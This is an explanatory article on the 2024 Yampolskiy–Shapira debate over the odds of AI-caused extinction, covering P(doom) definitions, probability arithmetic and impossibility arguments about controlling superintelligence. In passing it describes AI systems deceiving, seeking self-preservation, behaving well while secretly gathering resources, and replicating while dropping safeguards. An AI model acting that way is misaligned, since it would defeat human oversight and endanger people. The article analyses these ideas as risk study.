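# Roman Yampolskiy and Liron Shapira on whether superintelligent AI means near-certain doom

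## Who are Yampolskiy and Shapira, and what did they debate?

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Liron Shapira is a technology entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Both think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. In September 2024 they debated how likely this is. Yampolskiy put the probability at 99.999% and Shapira at 50%.

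### Terms

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) means the probability of X. There is no scientific way to determine the odds, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and the term is shorthand for a best guess. Some people count only extinction as "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a future in which humanity has lost control over society. In a 2026 conversation with the streamer Destiny, Shapira defined it loosely as permanently extinguishing humanity's future. Two people may therefore give different numbers partly because they are estimating different things.

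At the time of the debate, the expression was still insiders' slang. It reached a much wider audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation in a widely read post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10%, 20% or far more.

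Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. According to a summary of his interview *The Man Who Proved We Can’t Control AI*, Yampolskiy argues that an AGI could improve its own design, and that each version would be better at making the next until the process produced superintelligence. Narrow AI is built for one task or field, such as predicting protein structures. It lacks AGI's breadth but may outdo every human at its task.

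Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want or value. John Sherman, whose podcast For Humanity first aired the debate, offers "don't kill humans" as a minimal example of a value a system should have. Control is people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Either is possible without the other. Operators might keep a badly aligned system harmless by watching it closely and switching it off in time, and a well-aligned superintelligence might treat people kindly even though nobody could stop it. Three weeks after the debate, Sherman asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whether developers could control AI models before anyone had managed to align them.

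### The two speakers

Yampolskiy directs the Cyber Security Lab at Louisville. He was already worried about superintelligence before ChatGPT brought AI wide public attention. In March 2021 he was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021), which discussed whether anyone could control a superintelligence and why so few computer scientists and companies seemed concerned. In 2024, Sherman introduced him as a man who "famously" held a P(doom) of 99.999%.

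The title of Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, comes close to stating its thesis. If people cannot follow how a system reaches its decisions or foresee what it will decide, they have little basis for controlling it. In interviews, Yampolskiy applies this to superintelligence without exception. He argues in *The Man Who Proved We Can’t Control AI* that people will never fully understand or control such a system, and that they lose control at the step from narrow AI to AGI. On The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2345*, he maintained that nobody can guarantee safety once AI surpasses human intelligence. This is an impossibility argument, which claims that no method could achieve a goal, not merely that none has been found yet. Sherman usually complains on For Humanity that the makers of AI have no idea how to control their technology, a problem that more research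 might in principle solve. If Yampolskiy is correct, more research will not solve it, and the sensible course is not to build superintelligence.

Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* introduces Shapira as an investor, entrepreneur and rationalist. Rationalists in this sense are a community, centred on the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason in explicit probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Shapira's ties to the community go back to its early days. He founded Doom Debates to argue about AI extinction in public, and he belongs to PauseAI, which he described on Doom Debates as a volunteer organisation. PauseAI campaigns for a pause, an agreed or enforced halt to the development of more capable general AI.

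Shapira has a definite case for his P(doom) of 50%. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, he defended the claim that AI will likely drive humanity extinct. He argued that superintelligence is coming soon, that developers will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would settle into an arrangement deadly to people. He and Yampolskiy therefore agree on most of the danger. Shapira kept his estimate at 50% through two years of rapid progress in AI, and in 2026 he was still giving interviews about living with it.

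### The episode

Sherman, a former journalist, recorded the conversation for For Humanity, a podcast entirely about the threat of human extinction from AI. He published the 91-minute conversation as episode 44 on 4 September 2024. Two days later, Shapira cross-posted it on his own show, Doom Debates, as *Debate with Roman Yampolskiy* (2024).

Both guests had been on Sherman's programme before. Yampolskiy gave a two-part interview in November 2023, which touched on why the leaders of AI safety research disagree so widely and what would follow if the researchers who fear extinction were wrong. Shapira appeared in August 2024, three weeks before the debate, to go line by line through a *New York Times* column in which David Brooks told readers not to fear AI.

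Shapira's audience was used to hearing him as the pessimist. The list of episodes in Doom Debates' *Sitemap* shows what the programme's first months were like: Shapira answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Richard Sutton and a string of others who thought the fear of extinction overblown. In July 2024 Shapira had debated the economist Robin Hanson, whose P(doom) was below 1%. Against Yampolskiy the positions were reversed, and Shapira told his listeners that this was a rare debate in which he was "LESS doomy" than his opponent. (He was the host only of the cross-post. In the recording itself Sherman was the host and Shapira a guest.)

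Yampolskiy's figure was rare, but in November 2024 a pseudonymous guest called Nethys gave the same one in Doom Debates' *This Yudkowskian Has A 99.999% P(Doom)* (2024). A later guest, the science educator Justin Helps, told Shapira that he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70%.

Sherman began the evening at 75%, almost exactly midway between his two guests, though he wrote in his notes that this was "unrelated to their numbers".

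### The course of the conversation

A search found no transcript or captions of the episode, so the order of topics comes from the chapter list in Shapira's show notes. The notes do not give either speaker's position on each topic, so the views paired with the topics here come from other occasions, most of them later.

| Starts at | Chapter | Length (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | John Sherman's introduction | 5:21 |
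| 5:21 | Diverging views on AI safety and control | 7:03 |
| 12:24 | The challenge of defining human values for AI | 5:40 |
| 18:04 | Risks of superintelligent AI and potential solutions | 15:37 |
| 33:41 | The case for narrow AI | 11:40 |
| 45:21 | The concept of utopia | 3:12 |
| 48:33 | AI's utility function and human values | 7:15 |
| 55:48 | Challenges in AI safety research | 9:35 |
| 1:05:23 | Breeding program proposal | 8:42 |
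| 1:14:05 | The reality of AI regulation | 3:59 |
| 1:18:04 | Concluding thoughts | 5:15 |
| 1:23:19 | Celebration of life | about 7:45 |

The debate lasted 78 minutes, excluding Sherman's introduction and the closing item. The speakers began with their differences over safety and control. In an April 2026 interview on Triggernometry (2026), Yampolskiy argued that humanity had already lost the battle for control over superintelligence, although no such system yet existed.

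The talk then turned to human values. Anyone who wants to align a system has to specify what to align it with, but people disagree about what is good, change their minds, and often want conflicting things. Even Sherman's minimal rule, "don't kill humans," needs interpreting, because a system could obey it and still end the species by preventing all future births.

The longest chapter, at more than 15 minutes, covered the risks of superintelligence and possible remedies. Shapira later sorted the risks into two groups: people misusing AI, for example to make a bioweapon, and AI systems going rogue. He also splits the argument for doom into two questions, whether AI can kill everyone and, if it can, whether it will. Yampolskiy's list on Triggernometry was wider and included digital dictatorship and the complete displacement of human labour. He held that familiar safeguards such as filters and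 bans are largely ineffective against models that already show signs of deception and self-preservation.

They discussed narrow AI next, for nearly twelve minutes. Yampolskiy has since urged developers to turn to narrow systems before general superintelligence gets beyond anyone's control, and he was probably the one arguing for this in 2024.

After three minutes on utopia, the speakers came back to values in a more technical form, the utility function. This is a rule that gives every possible outcome *o* a number *U(o)* for how desirable it is. An agent that maximises expected utility compares its available actions and chooses the action *a* for which the sum

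Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U(o)*

over all outcomes is largest, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action. The difficulty for alignment lies in what the function leaves out. If people care about something that *U* does not count, its loss costs the agent nothing, and the agent will sacrifice it for the slightest gain in anything that *U* does count. A brief and vague description of a good world is thus a dangerous thing to hand to a powerful maximiser. However, developers do not write an explicit utility function into today's language models. They shape the models' behaviour by training, and how far the result acts like a maximiser of anything is a disputed question.

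Yampolskiy and Shapira spent the next nine and a half minutes on the state of AI safety research. This is a natural point for them to disagree, since an impossibility argument bears directly on whether the research can ever succeed.

The "breeding program proposal" is the oddest item on the list, and Shapira's notes do not explain who was to be bred or why. A later interview may offer some context. In October 2025 Shapira spoke to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advance human germline engineering (changes to DNA that children inherit). Shapira titled the interview *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* and, in presenting it, called engineering smarter humans one of the few viable solutions to alignment.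 It is only a guess that he or Yampolskiy had anything similar in mind a year earlier.

Yampolskiy and Shapira spent four minutes on regulation, less than half the time they spent on the breeding proposal. Shapira had recently hosted a debate on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Yampolskiy had talked with Sherman the year before about a drastic step the federal government could take to slow down the big AI companies.

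The speakers then gave their concluding thoughts. Neither set of show notes records a change in either man's number. Sherman asked listeners to say in the comments whether Yampolskiy or Shapira had shifted their views at all. The last chapter, the "celebration of life", is a regular closing feature of For Humanity, and on at least one other occasion it was a song.

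## Why does one say 50% and the other 99.999%?

Shapira has explained in some detail what his 50% covers. Yampolskiy's figure is harder to establish, because several versions circulate and most seem to come from other people.

### Where the numbers come from

The notes to the debate on Doom Debates describe the 99.999% as the probability of doom "from AGI", but they don't define doom for either man or set a time limit. Yampolskiy had discussed the question at length three months earlier with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman, not Yampolskiy, introduces the number, as "99.99 and many more nines". When Fridman asked how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation, Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman chose a hundred years. Yampolskiy then explained why he thought controlling such a system was hopeless,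 but he gave no percentage. He mentions "99.9" in the interview only when discussing software checking. He said engineers can become 99.9% confident that a program is correct, and can buy more confidence with more money, but can never reach 100%.

News outlets nevertheless took a P(doom) of 99.9% from the interview. Business Insider put it in a headline, and Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* presented it as his claim. Windows Central also reported that he recommended building a "perpetual safety machine", which he had called impossible. Axios has since printed 99.99%. The figure 99.999999% also circulates, though its original source is unclear. At 99.9%, humanity has one chance in a thousand of avoiding doom, compared with one in a hundred million at 99.999999%.

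Yampolskiy does not seem to mind which one people use. When the host of an Info-Tech interview asked him about 99.99% within a hundred years, he answered "Keep adding nines".

His idea of doom is broad. He told Fridman that superintelligence might kill everyone, make people suffer so much that they wish they were dead, or take away the work that gives their lives meaning. It might also keep them safe but powerless, like animals in a zoo. In a 2026 debate with Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, he summed up the various definitions as "a really bad outcome", according to Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*.

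If a comfortable life without control counts as doom, showing that nobody can control a superintelligence nearly establishes doom by definition. If only extinction counts, Yampolskiy also needs to show that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone.

In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira defined doom as the permanent loss, by 2050, of more than 99% of the value that the future could have held. He also offered a simpler test, which was whether the future would contain less value than the present. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, written by someone who had debated him at a conference, interpreted the 50% more narrowly, as the chance that AI would kill all of humanity "within our lifetimes".

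Counting only extinction as doom can give a very different answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once told Shapira that an AI catastrophe was likely but outright doom was very unlikely, because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. Marcus recalls the exchange in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, which explains why he later became more worried. However, Yampolskiy and Shapira both count more than extinction as doom, so definitions probably explain little of the gap between their estimates.

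### If someone builds it

A P(doom) may be conditional or unconditional. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker AI, the two are related by

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom | built)

where P(built) is the chance that someone builds superintelligence and P(doom | built) is the chance of doom if someone does. The philosopher Toby Ord has given both kinds of estimate, and AI Impacts lists them side by side. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%. If people create something more intelligent than themselves this century, he put the chance that humanity fails to survive in charge of its future at 20%.

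Yampolskiy usually speaks conditionally. "If we build general superintelligence, we would not be able to control it," he said on The Great Simplification (2026). In the debate with Mostaque, he credited the physicist Max Tegmark with giving two separate estimates, a high P(doom) if someone builds superintelligence and a much lower one if nobody ever does. Shapira's 50% by 2050 is unconditional, since it includes futures in which superintelligence arrives late or never.

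If, for illustration, the chance of someone building superintelligence by 2050 is 80%, Shapira's 50% implies a 62.5% chance of doom if it is built. If Yampolskiy's 99.999% also assumes that superintelligence is built, his overall chance of doom is just under 80%. That narrows the gap considerably but does not close it. If his figure doesn't make that assumption, it is very hard to defend, because it requires near-certainty that no war, chip shortage or ban will ever prevent superintelligence, and Yampolskiy himself campaigns for a ban.

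### Control that must never fail

Yampolskiy's case depends on how long safety has to last. He told Fridman that developers cannot make a superintelligence safe just once, because it will keep learning, rewriting itself and meeting people who want to misuse it. He compares keeping it safe to building a perpetual motion machine. Humanity, unlike a stolen credit card, cannot be replaced. Defenders also have to protect every point of attack, while an attacker needs only one weakness. He accepts that people may keep up for a while.

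He gave Fridman the example of a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. That comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If each carries an independent chance *p* of a fatal error, the chance of getting through all *N* of them is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

For even a 50% chance of surviving the century, *p* would have to be about 2 in 10¹⁹. No engineer has shown complex software to be anywhere near that reliable.

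The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them could be fatal, and neither assumption is obviously right. A system with good goals does not choose its goals again with each decision, and people or other systems might notice and repair most mistakes. Fridman made a related objection, that it is a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to an AI destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that damage grows with capability. A program that plays noughts and crosses can only lose a game, but a system able to affect all of humanity can harm all of humanity. This shows how bad the worst failure could be, but not how many failures would be that bad.

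He also gave reasons to expect the danger to persist. More computing power reliably produces more capable systems, he argued, but giving a safety organisation ten times the money would not make it ten times as productive. Small accidents may even do harm by getting people used to AI failures, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. A hostile system might also behave well for a decade while it gathered resources, so a long period without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

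### Shapira's three steps

Shapira's argument is about a dangerous period in the next few decades. At the Berkeley conference, audience members took turns challenging each step of the argument.

Shapira began by claiming that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon. He meant roughly within ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon. He used "godlike" to mean a system that would astonish us as much as the civilisation of 2046 would astonish someone from the year zero. One challenger thought electricity might run short. Shapira answered that much more efficient machines must be possible, because the human brain needs only 20 watts.

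He then argued that developers will not align the first such systems. They judge a model mainly by its outward behaviour, and a model may pass their tests without being aligned. He also expected evolution to favour systems that copy themselves and seize resources, like a computer virus that escapes its author. A challenger named Ishan objected that an untrained model has no inclination to kill anyone, so there is no hidden hostility for training to cover up. Shapira replied that it takes only one system that starts to replicate and drops its safeguards along the way. This reply works without hidden hostility, but it assumes that better-behaved systems and their operators will fail to stop the rogue one.

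The last step assumes that alignment succeeds, but only in the sense that each AI does what its owner wants. If at least five rival powers, and perhaps thousands, have such systems, Shapira expects something like a very unstable nuclear arms race, with each side tempted to strike before its rivals get further ahead.

Shapira named two ways people might survive. A single aligned superintelligence might get far enough ahead to keep all others in check, or several parties might be intelligent enough to foresee how destructive a war would be and agree to divide up the universe instead. He thought neither likely. Two challengers, William and Marius, pressed him on the first, arguing that if AI improves itself very quickly, a lead of a month or two could be enough to prevent the dangerous world of many rivals. Shapira tends to think self-improvement will be fast, but he conceded that he had not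 thought much about whether the leader's advantage would widen, and that he "could go either way".

The steps do not form a simple chain in which every link must hold. Once superintelligence arrives, either misalignment or rivalry is enough for disaster. Let *s* be the chance that it arrives by 2050, *m* the chance that it is fatally misaligned, and *e* the chance that rivalry is fatal if it is aligned. Then

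P(doom) = *s* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *e*]

Shapira gave no numbers for the steps. With *s* at 90%, and *m* and *e* at one in three each, the total is exactly 50%. But he argued on stage that misalignment was more likely than that. With *m* at 70% and *e* at 50%, the total rises to about 77%. Taken at face value, then, his arguments imply a figure higher than 50%. A plausible explanation is that he allows for being wrong. He introduced the third step by saying he knew smart people who disagreed with the second. In the interview about his 50%, he said he was flexible by "tens of percents" either way.

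### How much the time horizon explains

Shapira's estimate runs to 2050, Fridman asked about a century, and Yampolskiy wants safety forever. The longer the period, the more likely it is that something goes wrong. Shapira reasons this way about nuclear war, which he thinks has a 1% chance each year of throwing humanity back to the Stone Age. He says that surviving so far is no triumph at that rate.

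If the yearly risk is a constant *h*, the risk over *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

A 50% risk over the 26 years from 2024 to 2050 corresponds to a yearly risk of about 2.6%, or about 4.2% if the deadline is 2040. The table shows how the total risk grows if the yearly risk stays constant, and if it falls smoothly, halving every ten years.

| Yearly risk from 2024 | Total by 2050 | Total by 2124 | Long run |
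|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2.6% | 50% | 93% | Reaches 99.999% after about 430 years |
| Starts at 2.6% and halves every ten years | 27% | 32% | Levels off at about 32% |
| Starts just under 6% and halves every ten years | 50% | 56% | Levels off at about 56% |

With a constant yearly risk, both men's estimates could be right, but only if the 99.999% covered several centuries. To reach 99.999% within Fridman's hundred years, the yearly risk would have to be about 11%. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total stays well below 100% even over an infinite period. This is the weak point in the comparison with perpetual motion, because lasting safety does not require the risk to be zero.

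Shapira's figures suggest that the risk falls over time. In the 2026 interview he put the chance of a fatal loss of control by the early 2030s at 40%, and of doom by 2050 at 50%. Taking 2032 as the first date, that means about 8% a year until then and about 1% a year afterwards. These figures are rough, but the pattern fits Shapira's argument that if people get through the transition, perhaps because an aligned system is keeping the peace, most of the danger will have passed. Yampolskiy believes the risk will not fall, because the task of control never ends and gets harder as the systems improve. This disagreement explains more of the gap between their estimates than the choice of date does.

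### Odds of 99,999 to 1

A probability of 99.999% means odds of 99,999 to 1. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined estimates this extreme in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were concerned with arguments that a disaster, such as one caused by a particle accelerator, was almost impossible. When an argument yields a tiny probability, they pointed out, the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake may be much larger, and an honest estimate has to include it. The same reasoning applies to a tiny probability of survival:

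P(doom) = P(doom | sound) × P(sound) + P(doom | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose doom is certain if Yampolskiy's argument is sound and 50% likely if it is flawed. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the probability of doom is 0.99 + 0.005, or 99.5%. To reach 99.999%, Yampolskiy would need the chance of a flaw to be no more than 1 in 50,000.

Yampolskiy's own views on proof make such confidence hard to justify. He told Fridman that mathematicians have found errors in theorems accepted for hundreds of years, and that any proof is only as reliable as the people or programs that check it. An argument about the entire future of AI, much of it in ordinary language, is surely more likely to contain a mistake than an old theorem. Yampolskiy acknowledged that he could be wrong and said he dreamed of someone showing him how. He suggested, for example, that someone might find a way to build AI without neural networks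 that avoids the problems he describes, though he could not see how.

Yampolskiy's closest recorded reply is his explanation of "Keep adding nines". He told Info-Tech that each person he meets who has independent reasons to expect doom adds another nine. The arithmetic works if the reasons are independent. If each of five reasons alone makes doom 90% likely, humanity's chance of escaping all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the probability of doom is 99.999%. But people who worry about superintelligence tend to share assumptions, such as that it would pursue goals at odds with human survival. If all five reasons depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, together they cannot raise the probability of doom much above 95%. The people who discuss doom with Yampolskiy are also unlikely to be a random sample.

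### Do the numbers mean anything?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the danger at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such an estimate is "just making a wild guess", Axios reported. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns that people often give no time horizon, which makes their figures hard to compare. Even the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's pessimistic book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses concern about assigning a single P(doom), in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*.

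The physicist Brian Keating put the objection to Yampolskiy while hosting his debate with Mostaque. He called P(doom) poorly defined and compared it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several unknown factors. Keating said people quote the results but never work out the margin of error. Yampolskiy replied on Into the Impossible that he would enter zero for people's ability to predict, explain or control such systems, and that anything multiplied by zero is zero. Keating wanted to know how sure anyone can be that those factors are exactly zero, and this reply restates Yampolskiy's confidence without giving a margin of error.

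Keating also asked how anyone can make predictions about systems that are supposed to be unpredictable. Yampolskiy answered with the history of nuclear near misses, which does not settle the question. A novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting any moves, but only because the novice knows that the champion wants to win. If nobody can know what a superintelligence will want, that seems a reason to put the odds closer to even, at least on whether it would kill people.

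Shapira defends putting numbers on events that have never happened, arguing that bettors on prediction markets do it all the time and some are demonstrably good at it. This fairly answers the complaint that such probabilities are meaningless. It gives less support to any particular value of P(doom), because forecasters earn their reputations by being right about many questions, and nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction that comes true. A forecaster would need an especially long record to support a claim of 99.999%, since someone who used that figure correctly would be wrong only once in 100,000 times.

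Shapira does not claim that his 50% is very precise. He regards any double-digit estimate as reasonable, including the 12% he recalls from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. He says 50% partly to show how wrong he thinks people are when they say 0.01%, the figure he remembers policy analyst Dean Ball giving. By the same standard, he should also object to Yampolskiy's 99.999%, because it implies a 0.001% chance of avoiding doom, a tenth of the chance Ball gives to doom itself.

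Yampolskiy's practical conclusion requires far less certainty than 99.999%. When Fridman doubted that dangerous systems were close, Yampolskiy said that even a 10% chance that Fridman was wrong made it irrational to bet all of humanity on his being right.

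## Do the impossibility arguments show that superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Yampolskiy's near-certainty of doom rests on his claim that no method can fully control a superintelligence, which he has argued in a series of papers since 2019. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he complained that researchers were working on the control problem without first checking that it had a solution. Computer scientists normally try to establish that a problem is solvable before working on it.

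Yampolskiy took from Eliezer Yudkowsky a distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that someone has a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or merely "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky said he had always meant it in the weaker sense. Yampolskiy set out to prove mathematically that no system can offer both safety and human control with 100% certainty. He concentrated on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepted that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

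### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the system acts on | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The literal words of the order | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | The order, tempered by common sense | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder |
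| Aligned | The intention it infers behind the order | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Its own view of what is best for the passenger | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because the passenger could use a workout |

Yampolskiy writes that "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." Under explicit control, people are in charge, but the machine carries out even their foolish and malicious orders. Under delegated control, the machine is in charge, though people may be safe. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between these extremes that trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

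That claim is too strong for the car example. Most passengers would say that a taxi driver who waits for a safe place to stop is both obedient and safe. The compromise fails only if a guarantee is required, and Yampolskiy's arguments need to be read with that standard in mind.

### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", it has to disobey in order to obey, so it violates the order whatever it does. No AI can therefore obey every order. He distinguishes this order, which the AI breaks by following it, from an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which is merely unachievable.

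The logic holds if the order "Disobey!" refers to itself. If it means "disobey my next order", the AI can comply. But the paradox shows only that an AI can't obey every possible order, and useful control requires much less. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic, says that one system controls another if it can influence the other to bring about the states of the world that the first desires. "Disobey!" describes no state of the world, so failing to carry it out doesn't reduce a person's control under this definition. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, proposes testing whether people can stop, override, redirect, constrain and audit a system. An AI that responded to "Disobey!" by asking what the person meant could pass all five tests.

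Yampolskiy, too, thinks literal obedience is undesirable, because orders can be ambiguous, contradictory or malicious. Malicious orders give him a more serious argument than the paradox does. He argues that if an AI refuses orders from malicious people, everyone else also loses the freedom to use it as they see fit, but if it accepts them, people may lose much more than control. However, societies already handle dangerous technology by giving authority to some people and withholding it from others. A government can control its nuclear weapons even though ordinary citizens cannot launch them.

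He also quotes a purported proof that nobody can control all advanced AI at once. In its scenario, someone takes a program that its makers have proved safe, removes the safeguards and distributes the altered copy so widely that nobody can recall it. This is a real danger, but it depends on someone obtaining the program and on nobody preventing the release, and better security could change both.

### The halting problem

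A more rigorous argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this result in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) to argue that no program can reliably detect harm.

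They define containment as a procedure that stops a program from running if it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. The procedure needs a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program *R* will harm people when given input *D*. The proof shows that such a checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something that harms people.
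3. *T* can do no harm itself, because it runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* halts, and never does so if *T* runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether *T* halts:

 Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true ⇔ *T*(*I*) halts

5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm solves the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

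The proof is valid, but it has little to do with superintelligence, since it equally rules out a perfect harm checker for phone apps. It shows that no single method works for every program, but people may still be able to find the answer for the particular programs they care about. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. When they wrote, nobody had been able to determine whether about 40 candidates with only five internal states ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, found the answer for all of them, although the general problem remains undecidable.

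Designers can also choose which programs to build. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and they already do this for safety-critical software such as train scheduling. Designers could also use a checker that blocks every program it cannot verify as harmless. The theorem rules out a checker that classifies every program correctly, but it permits one that never lets a harmful program through and sometimes blocks a harmless one. How much useful AI such a checker would let through is an open question.

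Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to verification. They argued that verification works only for very restricted programs, while a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as input and need to be general enough to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Their argument has become stronger since 2016, because the leading AI systems are now trained neural networks. Such a network consists of billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and nobody has a formal definition of harm to check them against.

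But this obstacle differs from the one in the theorem. One pass through a standard network takes a fixed number of steps, and an operator can cap the number of passes, so it is easy to tell whether the computation will halt. Verification fails because networks are enormous and "harm" is vague, so it is impossible only in Yudkowsky's weaker sense that nobody can see a way to do it.

### Predicting a more capable mind

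*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) contains a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy adds that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give. If a decision weighed millions of factors, a full explanation would be too long to follow, and a short one would leave most of them out.

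However, a chess player can foresee losing to a strong engine without foreseeing its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* itself quotes a remark contrasting "the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Outcomes matter most for control. People can also check many answers they could never have found. For example, finding the two large primes that multiply to give a particular number may be extremely hard, but anyone with the right software can confirm the answer instantly.

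The chess prediction relies on knowing the engine's aim and its record of wins, and people would have neither for a superintelligence. Checking whether an economic plan would be good for people is also much harder, because there is no simple test. The argument from unpredictability therefore depends on alignment, since people could accept not foreseeing the system's decisions if they had good reason to trust its goals.

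Yampolskiy supports his case with a result from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, that regulators which respond to errors can never be perfect. They can act on a disturbance only after it has caused some of the error they are meant to prevent. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the room has cooled slightly. Thermostats still keep houses warm, so the result does not make regulation useless. Its importance depends on how much harm a small error does. A slightly cold room harms nobody, but Yampolskiy fears that people would not survive a superintelligence's first serious mistake.

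### Whose values?

The difficulty of specifying human values affects even formal definitions of alignment. Yampolskiy quotes one by a researcher named Worley. Let *U_H* be the utility function of a human and *U_A* that of an AI. The AI is aligned if, for every pair of options *x* and *y*,

*U_H*(*x*) ≤ *U_H*(*y*) implies *U_A*(*x*) ≤ *U_A*(*y*)

The condition means that the AI never prefers an outcome that the human likes less. An AI whose *U_A* gives every outcome the same number always meets this condition, even though it does not care whether people flourish or die out.

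The definition also assumes that *U_H* exists, but it may not exist for a group. Suppose three people rank three possible futures, from best to worst, as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No utility function can represent the majority's preferences, because *U*(X) would have to be greater than *U*(Y), *U*(Y) greater than *U*(Z), and *U*(Z) greater than *U*(X).

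Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Yampolskiy counts this as delegated control. He argues that an AI serving a distant, improved version of humanity would have to replace present people or remake them. The improved version might even decide that having children is wrong and let the species end. He also claims that people are neither safe nor in control as long as a superintelligence's values differ from theirs, which seems too strong. Patients can take advice from doctors with different priorities and stay in control as long as they can refuse the treatment.

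*Personal Universes* (2019) presents his own, more unusual proposal for reconciling people's values, which is to give each person a separate simulated world designed around what they value. People would not have to vote on X, Y and Z because each could have their favourite. The paper makes an exception for people who want others to be worse off, since a private world cannot give them that. The proposal would also disappoint anyone who wants to share a life with a real person who has different wishes.

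Even if everyone liked their world, the simulations would need computers in the physical world, and whoever controls those computers could change or switch off every world on them. If a superintelligence runs them, people depend on it for their entire surroundings. The paper acknowledges the problem of "securing base reality" and leaves the safety of the infrastructure to future work. The proposal may settle disagreements between people, but it only works if someone has already solved the control problem.

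### Impossible or merely unsolved?

Shapira's case for doom does not need an impossibility argument. One claim he defended in Berkeley was "We won't align the first ASIs" (artificial superintelligences). This is a forecast of what developers will do, and someone could accept it while believing that they would succeed with another fifty years. Shapira also claims that even aligned systems would end in a deadly rivalry, and he hopes that one aligned superintelligence might keep the peace. In both cases he assumes that alignment can succeed. He therefore appears to think alignment is possible but unlikely to be solved in time.

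People much more pessimistic than Shapira take the same view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, which leaves open the possibility that better methods could work. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years and no penalty for failure. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

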